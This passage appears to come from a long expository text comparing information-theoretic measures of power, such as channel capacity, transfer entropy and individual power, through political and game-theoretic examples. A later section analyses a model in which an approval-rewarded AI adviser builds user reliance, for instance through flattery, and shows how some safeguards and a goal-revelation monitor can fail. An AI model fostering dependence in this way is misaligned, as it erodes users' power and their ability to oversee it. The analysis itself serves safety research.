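Applying M to real politics was difficult. Dahl and two colleagues ranked 34 US senators by comparing how often, between 1946 and 1954, the Senate passed bills that each one supported and bills that each one opposed. They had no systematic record of what senators did before a vote, so they used the votes themselves. A senator who guessed how the majority would vote and always joined it would therefore rank highest, even though the Senate would be influencing the senator. Dahl calls this the problem of the chameleon. Ranking such a senator highest is the same mistake as crediting A with influence over a disconnected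 machine whose states A merely repeats.

### Anticipated reactions and the agenda

The political scientist Carl Friedrich had already described a kind of influence that leaves almost no record. A senior British official said that public opinion had forced the Foreign Office to change its policy only once. Friedrich replied that officials discussed almost daily how the public and Parliament would react to each possible step. They avoided unpopular decisions, so they rarely had to reverse one. Friedrich called this the rule of anticipated reactions.

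If protests occur over only one decision in a thousand, and force its reversal, the information passing from protests to decisions is at most h(0.001) ≈ 0.011 bits per decision, where h is the binary entropy function. This figure does not include the plans that officials dropped because they expected a protest.

Anticipation can also make A look more powerful than A is. In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) consider a president who sends Congress only the bills that it is likely to pass. Every bill becomes law because the president has adapted to Congress. Suppose Congress would pass only two of ten possible bills. The president's capacity over the resulting law is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, because the outcome can be either of the two laws or none. If Congress would pass all ten, the capacity would be at least log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. In both cases, every bill the president sends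 could become law.

Bachrach and Baratz also argue that studies of decisions miss what they call nondecision-making. Powerful people can limit decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths and procedures. If a mining company ensures that a town council never discusses pollution, the council's voting record won't show the company's influence. An analyst calculating channel capacity can also miss this influence by including only the issues on which the council has voted. The channel's output has to include votes the council might have held.

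In *Nondecisions and Power*, Debnam (1975) objects that analysing decisions can do everything the concept of nondecisions requires, and that the concept confuses covert control by particular people with a general bias in how a community works. The second objection matters for measurement. If a council ignores pollution because its rules have always favoured industry, and would do so whatever a company did, the company has no capacity to influence the agenda, however much it benefits.

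### Power as a capacity

The philosopher Peter Morriss called the error of equating power with its exercise the "exercise fallacy". A second error, the "vehicle fallacy", is to equate power with the resources that give rise to it. A supervisor with a "stop" button has a resource, but whether the button gives the supervisor power depends on the line and the machine. The political scientist Dowding replies that equating power with resources is not an error if one measures the resources in relation to those of others.

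Morriss also distinguishes ability, which is what someone could do in suitable conditions, from ableness, which is what they can do in their actual conditions. A supervisor who knows how to work the control panel but is locked out of the building has the ability to stop the machine but not the ableness. Transfer empowerment in the present situation corresponds to ableness.

The 1974 edition of Lukes's *Power* defined power through cases in which A affects B against B's interests. Lukes later accepted Morriss's criticism, and the second edition (2005) describes power as a capacity that A may never exercise or need to exercise. Lukes is best known for a third kind of power, besides winning decisions and controlling the agenda, in which A shapes what B wants so that no conflict arises. Transfer entropy and transfer empowerment both take B's policy as given, so they leave out anything A did earlier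 to shape it.

In *Toward a theory of social power* (1972), the philosopher Alvin Goldman makes the capacity view more exact by asking what would happen if A wanted a certain outcome. In a simplified version with two possible outcomes, A has power over an issue if whichever outcome A wanted would occur. The person on the street corner lacks this power because, although the drivers keep to the right as that person wants, they would not keep to the left if the person wanted that instead.

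Goldman's test and capacity usually agree, but they differ when A misunderstands B. A supervisor who doesn't know that the machine always defies orders has 1 bit of capacity but fails the test. Gilabert, in *A Broad Definition of Agential Power*, likewise ties power to what agents can voluntarily determine, which excludes a supervisor who operates the reversing button without seeing the machine.

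The philosopher David Braybrooke objected that Goldman's analysis attributes power to people too early. As Goldman reports in *Power, time, and cost*, Braybrooke argued that the analysis would give Richard Nixon the power in 1940 to nominate a Chief Justice in 1970, when he had at most the ability to acquire that power. Capacity raises the same problem because it depends on the length of the horizon. The supervisor who is two steps from the control panel has zero capacity over a horizon of two steps and 4.25 bits over a horizon of ten. An analyst can report both figures without deciding which is "really" power.

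*Power and Luck* argues that every conception of power reflects some moral and political viewpoint, even one that its author presents as purely analytic. Calculating a capacity in bits is not neutral either, because someone still has to choose which of B's states are worth distinguishing.

### Domination without interference

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that unexercised power can be a wrong in itself. Pettit's standard example is a slave whose kindly master never interferes. The slave can do as they please, but only while the master's goodwill lasts. Pettit calls this domination and defines freedom as its absence, an idea that has since inspired a quantitative measure of power.

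On Pettit's account, B is dominated in the room with eight doors even if A never touches the switch that locks them. But Pettit counts power as domination only if A can use it as A pleases. If a court must approve every use of the switch, A may still be able to lock the doors, and one cannot tell from the number of bits whether the court protects B's interests.

One objection is that a capacity A would never use may matter little. The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer argue against Pettit that freedom depends on how likely interference is. If there is a one in a thousand chance that A locks the doors, B loses 0.003 bits of empowerment on average, although A could remove all 3 bits.

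Bachrach and Baratz give two examples of an option that was physically available but gave its holder little control, because other people saw that it would go unused. Indian protesters sat on railway tracks in defiance of the British, correctly judging that the British put human life above obedience to their orders. In the early 1960s, the United States could not restrain President de Gaulle of France by threatening to withdraw its nuclear protection, because withdrawal would have been a disaster for the United States too.

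These examples show that unused capacity is a poor guide to what B will do when B knows that A won't use it. They are less damaging to Pettit, whose concern is that B depends on A's will. The probability of one in a thousand also describes A as A is now. If A is replaced or comes to want something else, B faces the same switch, but the probability that it will be used may be different. The probability is the better guide to next week's events, but the capacity is at least as relevant to deciding whether to install the switch at all.

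### Actual and potential power in games

Game theory can represent what each person wants as well as what each can do. *A mathematical theory of power* (De Luca, 2024) uses this to define actual and potential power separately. Under its unusual definition of actual power, A has positive power over B if B acts for A's sake, and negative power if B acts to harm A. Actual power in this sense concerns whose interests B serves, whereas realized influence concerns how much B's behaviour varies with A's.

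For two players, De Luca writes

U_B = f U_A + (1 − |f|) u_B.

Here u_B is B's own payoff, U_B is what B acts to maximize, and f is B's sympathy for A, which lies between −1 and 1. When f = 0, B considers only its own payoff. B acts almost entirely for A when f is near 1 and almost entirely against A when f is near −1.

In one example, four peasants choose how many hours to work for a landowner. The hourly wage is 20 minus the total hours they work, the effort of each hour lowers a peasant's payoff by 1, and the landowner wants as much work as possible. The table gives the equilibrium when no peasant has any sympathy for the landowner, when one has a sympathy of 0.8, and when all four do.

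| Who submits to the landowner | Wage | Hours worked by each peasant | Net earnings of each peasant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4.8 | 3.8 | 14.4 |
| One peasant | 4 | 7 for that peasant, 3 for the others | 21 for that peasant, 9 for the others |
| All four | 1.6 | 4.6 | 2.8 |

A single peasant gains by submitting, but if all of them submit, they end up much poorer. The landowner makes no decisions in this simplified game, so an agent can have actual power in De Luca's sense with no actions, and therefore with no capacity over anyone.

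The reverse case, a player with options and no need to use them, is the "Lutheran Game". It has two players, God and Man. God chooses between damnation, which gives Man a payoff of −100, and salvation, which gives Man 100. God's own payoff is the same either way, and Man has no choice to make. De Luca calculates God's potential power over Man from how Man's payoff would change with God's sympathy, f:

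1. If f is 0, God is indifferent, and every mixture of the two choices is an equilibrium. Man's payoff, averaged over these equilibria, is 0.
2. If f is positive, however small, God chooses salvation and Man receives 100.
3. If f is negative, God chooses damnation and Man receives −100.
4. Potential power is the area between Man's payoff and its value at f = 0, P = ∫ |π(f) − π(0)| df, taken from f = −1 to f = 1. Here π(f) is Man's payoff when God's sympathy is f. The area is 100 × 1 + 100 × 1 = 200.
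5. Dividing by the range of Man's payoffs, 100 − (−100) = 200, gives 1, the highest possible score.

Strangely, if God saves Man out of sympathy in this game, Man has actual power over God, because God is acting for Man's sake. Any sympathy Man has for God does not change this. De Luca introduced potential power because we would naturally see all the power in this game as God's.

Capacity gives a similar result to potential power, since God's choice settles Man's fate and the channel carries 1 bit. But capacity doesn't depend on how much an agent would lose by acting. Suppose God's own payoff is higher by c if Man is damned. God then chooses damnation at f = 0, and chooses salvation only if 200f > (1 − f)c. This requires a sympathy above 0.048 if c = 10 and above 0.5 if c = 200, so De Luca's score falls to 0.95 and 0.5 respectively, while the capacity is 1 bit in both cases. De Luca's measure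 therefore partly answers the objection about power that nobody would use, because it gives less weight to favours that only a very sympathetic agent would do.

A later version, in De Luca's *Mapping Power Relations* (2025), drops this feature and compares only the two extremes, in which A cares only about helping B or only about harming B. God's score is then 1 whatever salvation costs. The paper also describes a measure by Görlach and Motz that replaces A's preferences with others and calculates how much the probabilities of the outcomes change. This is close to Goldman's question of what would happen if A wanted something else.

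A's potential power over B can become actual once B knows about it. B may then favour A in the hope of a reward or out of fear of punishment. De Luca notes that this works only if B has something to offer, so B must also have some potential power over A. God's power over Man remains purely potential because Man has no choices and nothing matters to God, which leaves Man with no potential power over God. Even when both sides have potential power, De Luca does not predict whether or how it will become actual.

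### A veto, a standing order and a threat

Three simple cases show what values the information measures give for unexercised power. In each case, every signal arrives and nothing happens by chance, which keeps the numbers simple.

In the first case, B draws up a spending plan each month and carries it out unless A vetoes it. A has never vetoed a plan. As with the supervisor who never sends "stop", the transfer entropy from A to B is 0 but the capacity is positive, here 1 bit per month.

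But B may also choose plans with the veto in mind. Suppose B would pick freely among eight plans if A had no veto, but now always submits the only one A would accept. B makes that choice before A acts, so it does not appear in the channel's table. The capacity is still 1 bit because it measures only A's ability to block this month's plan and leaves out the seven plans B abandoned.

In the second case, A once told a watchman, B, to lock a gate every night, and B has done so ever since. The transfer entropy is again 0, because the order never changes. If the record goes back to the day A chose the order, the directed information can include that choice, but only once.

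A's capacity to influence B depends on why B obeys. Two watchmen may have identical records of locking the gate, but A has a capacity of 1 bit per night over a watchman who would leave it open if A said so, and none over one who locks it out of habit and would ignore any new instruction.

Capacity is the same whether someone obeys out of fear or out of conviction. Bachrach and Baratz describe an armed sentry who orders a man in uniform to halt. The man stops because, as a trained soldier, he believes in obeying sentries, and he would have stopped even if the sentry had been unarmed. They call this authority and reserve "power" for cases in which someone gives way to a threat. If the man would have kept walking without the order, the sentry has 1 bit of capacity over his movements, whether he stops out of fear or conviction.

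The third case is a threat that works so well that A never has to carry it out. Suppose Jones is certain to read the book if the professor threatens to fail him, and certain not to otherwise. The professor makes the same threat every year, so Jones always reads the book and the professor never fails him. The transfer entropy is 0, whether the output is Jones's reading or his grade.

The choice of output determines what the capacity measures. The professor could pass or fail Jones regardless of what Jones had read, so the capacity from the professor's grading to Jones's grade is 1 bit. This measures the harm the professor could do. The capacity from the grading to the reading is 0, because the grade comes after the holidays, too late to change what Jones read. Jones reads because of what he expects the professor to do, but the calculation treats Jones's policy and the expectations behind it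 as fixed.

| Case | Transfer entropy (bits) | Capacity (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Veto never used | 0 | 1 |
| Standing order, and B would follow a new one | 0 | 1 |
| Standing order, and B would ignore a new one | 0 | 0 |
| Threat never carried out, effect on Jones's grade | 0 | 1 |
| Threat never carried out, effect on Jones's reading | 0 | 0 |

For Bachrach and Baratz, the threat is the clearest case of power in the table. They distinguish power, in which B complies, from force, in which A has to carry out the threat, and they call the use of force an admission of defeat. Transfer entropy can rise when a threat fails. If Jones leaves the book unread in 10% of years and the professor fails him in a random half of those years, the transfer entropy from the grading to his grade is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 bits per year. If the professor fails him every time he hasn't read it, the figure returns to 0,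 because Jones's own behaviour now predicts his grade. By this measure, the more consistent professor has less realized influence, even though Jones is probably more obedient under him.

### Comparing A's announced policies

To include Jones's compliance, the analysis has to begin before Jones decides. Let the input be the policy that A announces, such as "I will fail you if you don't read the book" or "I will pass you either way", and let the output be what B then does. The influence of A's announcements is

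max over p(π) of I(Π; Y),

where Π is the announced policy, π is one of its possible values, and Y is B's behaviour. B's policy is now free to change with the announcement. What remains fixed is how B forms expectations from announcements and acts on them.

In the simplified case, the result for Jones's reading is 1 bit instead of 0. With Dahl's original probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, it is 0.919 bits. A professor who makes the same threat every year still has a realized influence of 0, because this year's announcement is the same as last year's. Potential and realized influence therefore differ for policies, as they did for actions.

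An announcement can carry more information than the punishment behind it. Suppose the professor can name any of eight books, and Jones will read whichever one he must read to pass. The professor's influence over his reading is log₂ 8 = 3 bits, even though the only sanction, passing or failing him, is one bit. In the room with eight doors, a one-bit switch could remove 3 bits of B's empowerment, whereas here a one-bit sanction lets the professor choose which of the eight books Jones reads.

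Suppose a professor threatens to fail a student, Jones, unless he reads a book. According to Bachrach and Baratz, Jones will comply only if he understands what the professor wants, regards failing as a loss, cares more about that loss than about what he gives up by reading, and believes that the professor would carry out the threat. If Jones gains G by ignoring the book, would lose L by failing, and thinks the professor would fail him with probability q, he reads if qL > G. If L is five times G, he reads if q is above 0.2.

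The professor's power to fail Jones is the same at every value of q, so capacity over the grade doesn't show whether the threat works. We can test that by comparing how often Jones reads the book after each announcement. If he believes a random half of the threats, he reads it 50% of the time after a threat and 1% of the time otherwise, and the professor's influence over his reading falls from 0.919 to 0.286 bits. The influence of the British over the protesters on the tracks was close to 0.

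A list of announcements should therefore include only those that B might believe, whether or not A would honour them. A successful bluff changes B's behaviour as much as a sincere threat, and it can last a long time. Bachrach and Baratz warn that threats lose their credibility if A repeatedly fails to carry them out, but a student who always reads the book never finds out what would have happened if he hadn't.

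Dahl's M compares a threat with doing nothing, which works only if B expects no penalty when A is silent. If the professor is known for failing students who skip the reading, Jones may read the book without hearing any threat. His chance of reading it is then 0.99 with or without a threat, so M is 0. To detect the professor's influence, the analyst has to ask what Jones would do if the professor made a believable promise not to fail him. The same problem arises with Friedrich's officials, because no one had to warn them that the public might object.

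Past announcements are often a poor guide to these probabilities. If a professor threatens only the students least likely to read, they may read less than the others even if the threat strongly affects each of them. A fair comparison needs announcements that do not depend on how likely B already was to comply, as when the professor picks at random which students to threaten. The announcements must also change what B expects. If Jones believes that the professor will fail him for not reading, with or without a threat, then the threat will not affect whether he reads, and the calculation will give 0 even though he reads only out of fear.

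## Whether channel capacity measures power over others

Unlike transfer entropy, channel capacity reflects a veto that A has never used, so it is an obvious candidate for a measure of power. But A can have a large channel capacity over B and still be unable to get B to do anything that A wants, or anything that matters to B.

### Bits and stakes

Suppose A can set B's display to any of 256 colours, and A's colleague can switch B off. A's capacity over B is log₂ 256 = 8 bits, and the colleague's is 1 bit. Yet most people would say the colleague has more power over B.

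The problem is even clearer when one person has both controls. If the display goes dark when B is off, that person can produce 257 outcomes, for a capacity of log₂ 257 ≈ 8.006 bits. Losing the off switch would reduce that capacity by only 0.006 bits, while losing the colour control would reduce it by 7.006 bits.

Capacity depends only on how well an observer can tell B's states apart. An analyst who thinks colours are unimportant can leave them out of the description of B's state, which reduces A's capacity to 0. But the analyst has to make that judgement about stakes before calculating anything.

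*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) rejects empowerment as a measure of lost power for a similar reason. A loss in bits doesn't show what people can still attain by their own standards.

### Costs, motives and skill

A may have reason to use a channel sparingly. Suppose each "stop" ruins a batch of work, so the supervisor on the noisy line can send it in at most 2% of steps. A can then convey at most 0.049 bits per step instead of 0.531. An analyst can account for this by limiting the average loss from A's actions, much as researchers limit the average force of a push. However, the lower figure may understate A's power, because one "stop" in fifty steps could be enough to prevent every serious accident.

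Channel capacity does not depend on motives. A supervisor who would resign rather than halt the machine has the same capacity as one who is eager to halt it, so capacity poorly predicts what will happen to B.

Capacity also assumes that A can carry out the policy that maximizes it. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, point out that this policy is usually highly random, hard to find, and "has no real use" for the person whose power it is supposed to describe.

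They model imperfect skill with a standard formula in which people choose better options more often, but not always. Suppose A has a panel of k buttons, each of which puts B into a different mode, and A wants one particular mode. A presses the right button with probability e^β/(e^β + k − 1), where a higher β means greater skill. For β = 3:

| Buttons on the panel | A's capacity over B (bits) | Chance that A presses the right button |
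|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 95% |
| 19 | 4.25 | 53% |
| 256 | 8 | 7% |

Each new button raises the capacity and makes it less likely that A gets the mode they want.

### Control over things that nobody wants

Even a skilled agent that loses nothing by acting can have a large capacity but no useful power. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who proved the chain of inequalities from goal attainment to capacity, give an example. A person stands in a hall with four rooms and a board of seven switches. At each of three steps, the person can try to enter a room, flip a switch or wait. The person wants to enter one particular room, which is equally likely to be any of the four. A robot decides whether the doors or the switches work.

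If only the switches work, the person can make any of seven flips or do nothing at each step. These eight actions are distinguishable, so three steps allow 8³ = 512 sequences of states, and the capacity is 9 bits. If only the doors work, the person can wait in the hall throughout or enter any of the four rooms at any of the three steps, after which they stay there. That makes 13 sequences, or 3.70 bits.

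| What the robot allows | Capacity (bits) | Goal revelation (bits) | Chance of attaining the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches only | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Doors only | 3.70 | 2 | 1 |

A robot that maximized the person's capacity would therefore keep the doors locked. In the top row, the person keeps trying a locked door, so realized influence is 0 too. The person could instead use the switches to signal which room they want, but this would reveal at most 2 bits and would not open the door.

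For N rooms, m switches and T steps, the capacities are T log₂(m + 1) bits with the switches and log₂(NT + 1) bits with the doors. The gap has no upper limit. With four rooms, 100 switches and ten steps, the capacities are 66.6 bits with the switches and 5.36 bits with the doors.

The same numbers apply to influence over another agent. Suppose B is a robot that has seven lamps and can drive to any of four rooms. If B lets A switch the lamps but ignores every instruction about where to go, A has 9 bits of capacity over B. If B goes where A says but controls its own lamps, A has 3.70 bits.

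The example depends on nobody caring about the switches. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues argue that real environments are often like this, because human goals are few and coarse compared with the number of states the world can be in. People care whether a room is clean, but not where each speck of dust lies.

### Swapped wires

A channel can also carry exactly the information A cares about and still give A the wrong result every time. Suppose A has one button to make B run and another to make it halt. Each works 90% of the time, and otherwise B jams. A is equally likely to want B to run or to halt, and presses the matching button. An observer learns what A wanted if B runs or halts, and learns nothing if B jams, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits.

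Now suppose someone swaps the wires, and A doesn't notice. B then runs when A wants it to halt, and vice versa. An observer who knows about the swap can still infer A's goal 90% of the time, so revelation is still 0.9 bits. The capacity is also still 0.9 bits, but A never attains the goal.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove this for any number of equally likely goals. If pursuing one goal never brings about another, and the rewiring gives every goal some other goal's outcomes, then revelation stays the same and every goal's chance of attainment falls to 0. So no formula based on revelation alone can guarantee that people get anything they want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare this with Reddy, Levine and Dragan's observation that shuffling the keys of an interface leaves the information from the user's commands to the next state unchanged.

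The proof keeps A's behaviour fixed. Once A notices that the wires are crossed, A can press the other button and succeed 90% of the time again. With two buttons this takes a few tries, so capacity gives a fair idea of what A will soon be able to do, but with hundreds of buttons A could lack useful control for a long time.

The swap matters for monitoring as well. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive a lower limit on goal revelation that an analyst can estimate from logs, provided the logs record which goal each person pursued:

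revelation ≥ P log₂(P/Q) + (1 − P) log₂[(1 − P)/(1 − Q)].

The limit calculated from P and Q has been suggested as a way to track how much power the users of an AI system retain. P is the share of interactions in which people attain the goal they pursued. Q is the average share of candidate goals that an interaction satisfies, whether or not anyone wanted them. With the correct wiring, P = 0.9 and Q = 0.45, and the limit is 0.654 bits. With the wires swapped, P falls to 0 and Q stays at 0.45, but the limit rises to 0.862 bits. An analyst who watched only the limit might conclude that users had gained control, so a monitor also needs to report P.

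### How often the measures agree

Because designed examples can make a rare problem look common, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 randomly generated environments of 50 states each. In each state, a person chose once among eight actions, which led to five possible outcomes with random probabilities. Each outcome was a possible goal, and the person always took the action most likely to achieve their goal.

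Capacity averaged 0.585 bits and goal revelation averaged 0.497 bits, or 85% of capacity. Within an environment, the two measures ordered about 88% of pairs of states the same way. The same state ranked highest on both measures in only 57.8% of environments, though random picks among 50 states would match just 2% of the time. The state with the highest revelation ranked on average at the 98th percentile for capacity, so the disagreements were mild.

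Capacity agreed less well with attainment, putting about 79% of pairs of states in the same order as the floor from goal attainment. In these environments, that floor ranks states exactly as individual power does. Agreement between capacity and revelation also fell as the researchers added actions and outcomes.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation's design favoured agreement between the measures. The person might want any of the outcomes, unlike with the board of switches, and knew what every action did, unlike with the swapped wires. Adding unwanted outcomes or mistaken beliefs about actions could remove the agreement entirely. The simulation is therefore better evidence that the measures differ even in favourable conditions than that capacity is usually a good substitute for attainment.

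### Measuring what A could attain

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) takes account of goals, which capacity leaves out, by averaging the best value an agent could obtain over many possible reward functions. The paper argues that empowerment requires an arbitrary choice of horizon, and gives examples in which two states have equal empowerment at every horizon although one offers more control over the path. It acknowledges that a capacity calculated over whole paths might solve this. Oberman replies that the average depends on an assumed distribution of rewards, and is high in any state where rewards arrive no matter what the agent does.

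Heitzig and Potham use probabilities of attaining goals instead of rewards. A goal g is a set of states that someone might want to bring about. The capability C(g, s) is the discounted chance that a person in state s would attain g if they pursued it:

- C(g, s) = 1 if s already satisfies g.
- C(g, s) = 0 if the interaction has ended without attaining g.
- Otherwise, C(g, s) = γ × the expected value of C(g, s′), where s′ is the next state and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1.

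Individual power combines these capabilities:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(g, s)^ζ, summed over all the goals on a list.

Heitzig and Potham derive the second formula from a set of requirements. For example, adding an unattainable goal must not change the result, and a person's total power in two unconnected situations must be the sum of their power in each. Reliable control must also count for more than unreliable control, which requires ζ to be above 1. They suggest ζ = 2. Someone who can attain either of two goals with certainty then has log₂ 2 = 1 bit, while someone with a 50% chance of attaining whichever of four goals they choose has log₂(4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits. With ζ = 1, both would have 1 bit.

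An analyst can measure A's power over B using a list of goals that concern only B's states. For the noisy line, one goal is that B runs in the next step and the other is that B halts. A would achieve either goal with probability 0.9, so with ζ = 2 and no discounting, A's individual power is log₂(0.81 + 0.81) = 0.696 bits. The contented supervisor who never sends "stop" has the same score, because the calculation depends on what would happen if the supervisor wanted B to halt.

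The calculation needs B's policy, as capacity does, and also a model of how A would pursue each goal, which is how it accounts for skill. A's individual power is 0.86 bits for the panel with 2 buttons, 2.40 bits for 19 and 0.45 bits for 256. Heitzig and Potham show that the best number of buttons is (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), which is about 19 for β = 3 and ζ = 2. A robot that maximized a person's capacity would keep adding buttons past this number.

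They also prove that if A is fully rational, makes a single choice and has every outcome as a possible goal, then individual power with ζ = 1 is at least as high as capacity. On the noisy line, individual power is 0.848 bits and capacity is 0.531 bits. But if A presses the wrong button 30% of the time, A attains each goal with probability 0.66, and individual power falls to 0.40 bits.

The measure also gives B reasons to make itself easier to control:

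- If 10% of A's commands are mistakes, B can ask A to confirm each one. With γ = 0.99, one confirmation raises A's capability for each goal from 0.891 to 0.964. A second confirmation lowers it slightly, to 0.958, because it causes more delay.
- If B always does the opposite of what A says and A doesn't know this, A attains nothing. Once B announces how it will respond, A attains everything, although A's capacity stays at 1 bit.

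Heitzig and Potham designed the individual power score to measure how much power a person, here B, retains around a robot, and they want robots to keep that score high. They have not yet studied how one person can affect what another is able to attain.

The measure has the same problem with stakes. By design, it depends only on the number of attainable goals and their probabilities, not on what the goals are. If the list of goals includes each of the 256 display colours, control over the colour again counts as 8 bits and control over the off switch as 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham recognize that a list can distort the result if it divides some goals more finely than others. One way around this is to treat every state as a goal, but then each colour counts as a goal again. They also mention weighting each goal by its probability, which would help only if the weights reflected what people care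 about.

### Measuring what B can still guarantee

Oberman uses one measure for the power that A has and another for the power that B has left. The setting is an AI system, A, that can only give advice to a person, B. At each step, B follows the advice with probability ε and otherwise does what B would have done anyway.

B's guaranteed value is the most that B can secure by B's own choices, whatever A says:

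W(s, ε) = max over B's policies of [min over A's messages of V].

V is B's total discounted utility under a given utility function. B's power is the set of values of V that B can guarantee, one for each utility function. Two such sets cannot always be ranked, since one person can be richer but less mobile than another. To get a single number, an analyst has to choose a utility function, normally the one B had before receiving any advice.

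A's power is the reachable displacement, which is how far A could move B's behaviour from its normal course:

Dev(s, ε) = max over A's policies of TV(f_A, f₀).

Here f₀ describes how often B would be in each state and take each action without advice, and f_A describes the same with A's advice. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same event.

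In Oberman's simplest example, B repeatedly chooses between a hard task worth 1 and an easy one worth 0, and would always choose the hard one if left alone. A can recommend either task. The last column gives A's capacity over B's choice in this example.

| Share of B's choices that follow advice (ε) | B's guaranteed value per step | A's reachable displacement | A's capacity (bits per step) |
|---|---|---|---|
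| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.055 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.322 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.763 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

None of these figures depends on what A actually recommends. Even if a kind adviser always recommends the hard task, so that B loses nothing, B's guaranteed value is still only 1 − ε, because B could not fully resist if the advice changed. Oberman presents this as a quantitative version of Pettit's idea of domination.

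The utility function captures the stakes. If the easy task were worth −100 instead of 0, B's guaranteed value at ε = 0.1 would fall from 0.9 to −9.1, but A's displacement and capacity would not change. Oberman acknowledges that displacement cannot distinguish a minor change from a catastrophic one of equal probability.

### An adviser whose influence grows

People who find an adviser useful tend to check its advice less and less. Oberman therefore lets ε change from one step to the next:

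ε′ = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε).

The number η is how much a message builds reliance, and δ is how fast reliance fades. As ε rises, B's guaranteed value falls or stays the same for every utility function. The proof assumes that A can recommend anything B might do. Without this assumption, greater reliance can hurt A, for example if A can only say "do the easy task" but wants B to do the hard one.

Suppose A earns approval for each message, and B gives more approval the more B relies on A. A message that builds reliance, perhaps by flattering B, earns c less approval now but raises approval later. If each unit of reliance adds α to A's approval, building reliance pays only if A's discount factor γ is above

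γ* = c/[αη + c(1 − δ)].

With α = 1, c = 0.1, η = 0.01 and no fading, the threshold for γ is 0.909. An adviser with a lower γ, which cares less about the future, only answers questions. A more patient adviser builds reliance until ε reaches a level that approaches 1 as γ approaches 1. A reward for approval and a long enough relationship are sufficient for this, even if the adviser has no desire for power.

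Oberman uses this model to test three safeguards:

- **Checking before deployment that no message can shift B's behaviour by more than ε.** Every message passes, because ε is by definition the most that advice can shift behaviour in one step. The check does nothing to stop ε from growing.
- **Keeping ε below a fixed cap.** This limits the guaranteed value that B loses in any given state to at most the cap divided by (1 − γ)². With a cap of 0.05 and γ = 0.9, B could lose up to 5 out of a possible 10. A cap also doesn't undo past harm. If following bad advice once does permanent damage, and B follows it 5% of the time, B has only an 8% chance of avoiding the damage for 50 steps.
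- **Resetting the relationship regularly, so that ε returns to 0.** In the numerical example with γ = 0.95, the best policy for an adviser in sessions of up to 15 rounds is never to build reliance. In sessions of 16 rounds, building reliance pays.

The model assumes that B either follows the advice or ignores it, and never uses it to form a better plan, for example by guessing from a suggested detour that there is traffic ahead. It also leaves out changes in what B wants and the loss of B's own skills through disuse, so the real loss of power could be larger than these measures show.

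Channel capacity over a single step can also understate A's potential influence when B's reliance on A, ε, can grow. At the start, when ε = 0, A's capacity over B's next choice is 0. Over two steps it is positive, because A's first message can raise ε before the second. Oberman's two measures hold ε fixed, so they also leave out this potential unless an analyst recalculates them as ε changes.

### What each measure requires

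All four measures count power that A holds but does not use. They differ in what an analyst has to know and in whose power they describe.

| Measure | What it requires about B | What else it requires | Whose power it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel capacity | B's policy | A list of A's actions | A's power over B |
| Individual power | B's policy | A list of goals and a model of how A pursues them | A's power over B, if the goals concern B |
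| Reachable displacement | What B does without A, and how often B follows A | A list of A's messages | A's power over B |
| Guaranteed value | B's options, how often B follows A, and what B values | A list of A's messages | B's remaining power |

Individual power can also measure B's remaining power if B pursues the goals. It then requires A's actual policy and a model of how B would pursue each goal. Guaranteed value doesn't require A's policy, because it assumes the worst about A. This makes it suitable for assessing an adviser whose intentions are unknown, but it can make a harmless adviser look dangerous.

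In the room with eight doors, A's one-bit switch could remove 3 bits of B's empowerment, so B may have little power left even when A's score for power over B is low.

### The case for capacity

The strongest argument for capacity is that it needs no list of goals. Anyone who draws up such a list has to guess what people might want and may leave out something important. A system rewarded for a high score might also influence the list in its own favour. Capacity requires a list of actions and a description of B's states, which are often easier to check.

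Two results suggest that a measure that ignores goals can still be informative about how well an agent attains them. Song and colleagues' estimates for language model agents used no goals or rewards, yet mostly rose and fell with the agents' performance. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) trained assistants to increase a person's influence over future states, with no model of what the person wanted. It proves that, over a long enough horizon, this influence sets a lower limit on the square of the person's average reward.

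Both results concern effective empowerment, so they support capacity only indirectly. The proof also assumes that rewards are spread evenly over all states and that every state is reachable. The board of switches violates both assumptions because the person cares only about the rooms and the doors to them are locked.

Capacity has the second advantage of separating power from luck. Suppose B always runs at full speed, whatever A does. If A's list of goals includes "B runs" and "B runs at full speed", A attains both with certainty, and A's individual power is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. A's capacity is correctly 0, because A has no effect on B.

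Reachable displacement can be misleading in a similar way. If A can send only one message and cannot stay silent, B may still behave differently because of the message, which would make the displacement positive. But A has no choice, so the capacity is 0. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) recommends this case as a test for any claim about an agent's control. In its example, a system with a single available action keeps changing state, but its capacity is 0 over one, two and three steps.

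If a channel's capacity is 0, all the rows of its table are identical, so B's states have the same probabilities whatever A does. No policy A adopts can make any outcome for B more or less likely through that channel, regardless of stakes, skill or goals.

The conclusion applies only to the channel in the model. The channel from the professor's grading to whether Jones read the book had zero capacity, yet Jones read it because he expected to fail otherwise. A calculation can also miss real power if it leaves out some of A's actions, what A can observe, or the later steps.

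A small capacity is much less reassuring than a capacity of 0. If A can change the probability of some event by d, A's capacity is at least 1 − h((1 − d)/2), where h is the binary entropy function. A capacity of 0.01 bits therefore allows A to change the probability of an event by up to about 12 percentage points. A shift of that size hardly matters if the event is a change in the colour of B's display, but it matters a great deal if the event is B's destruction.
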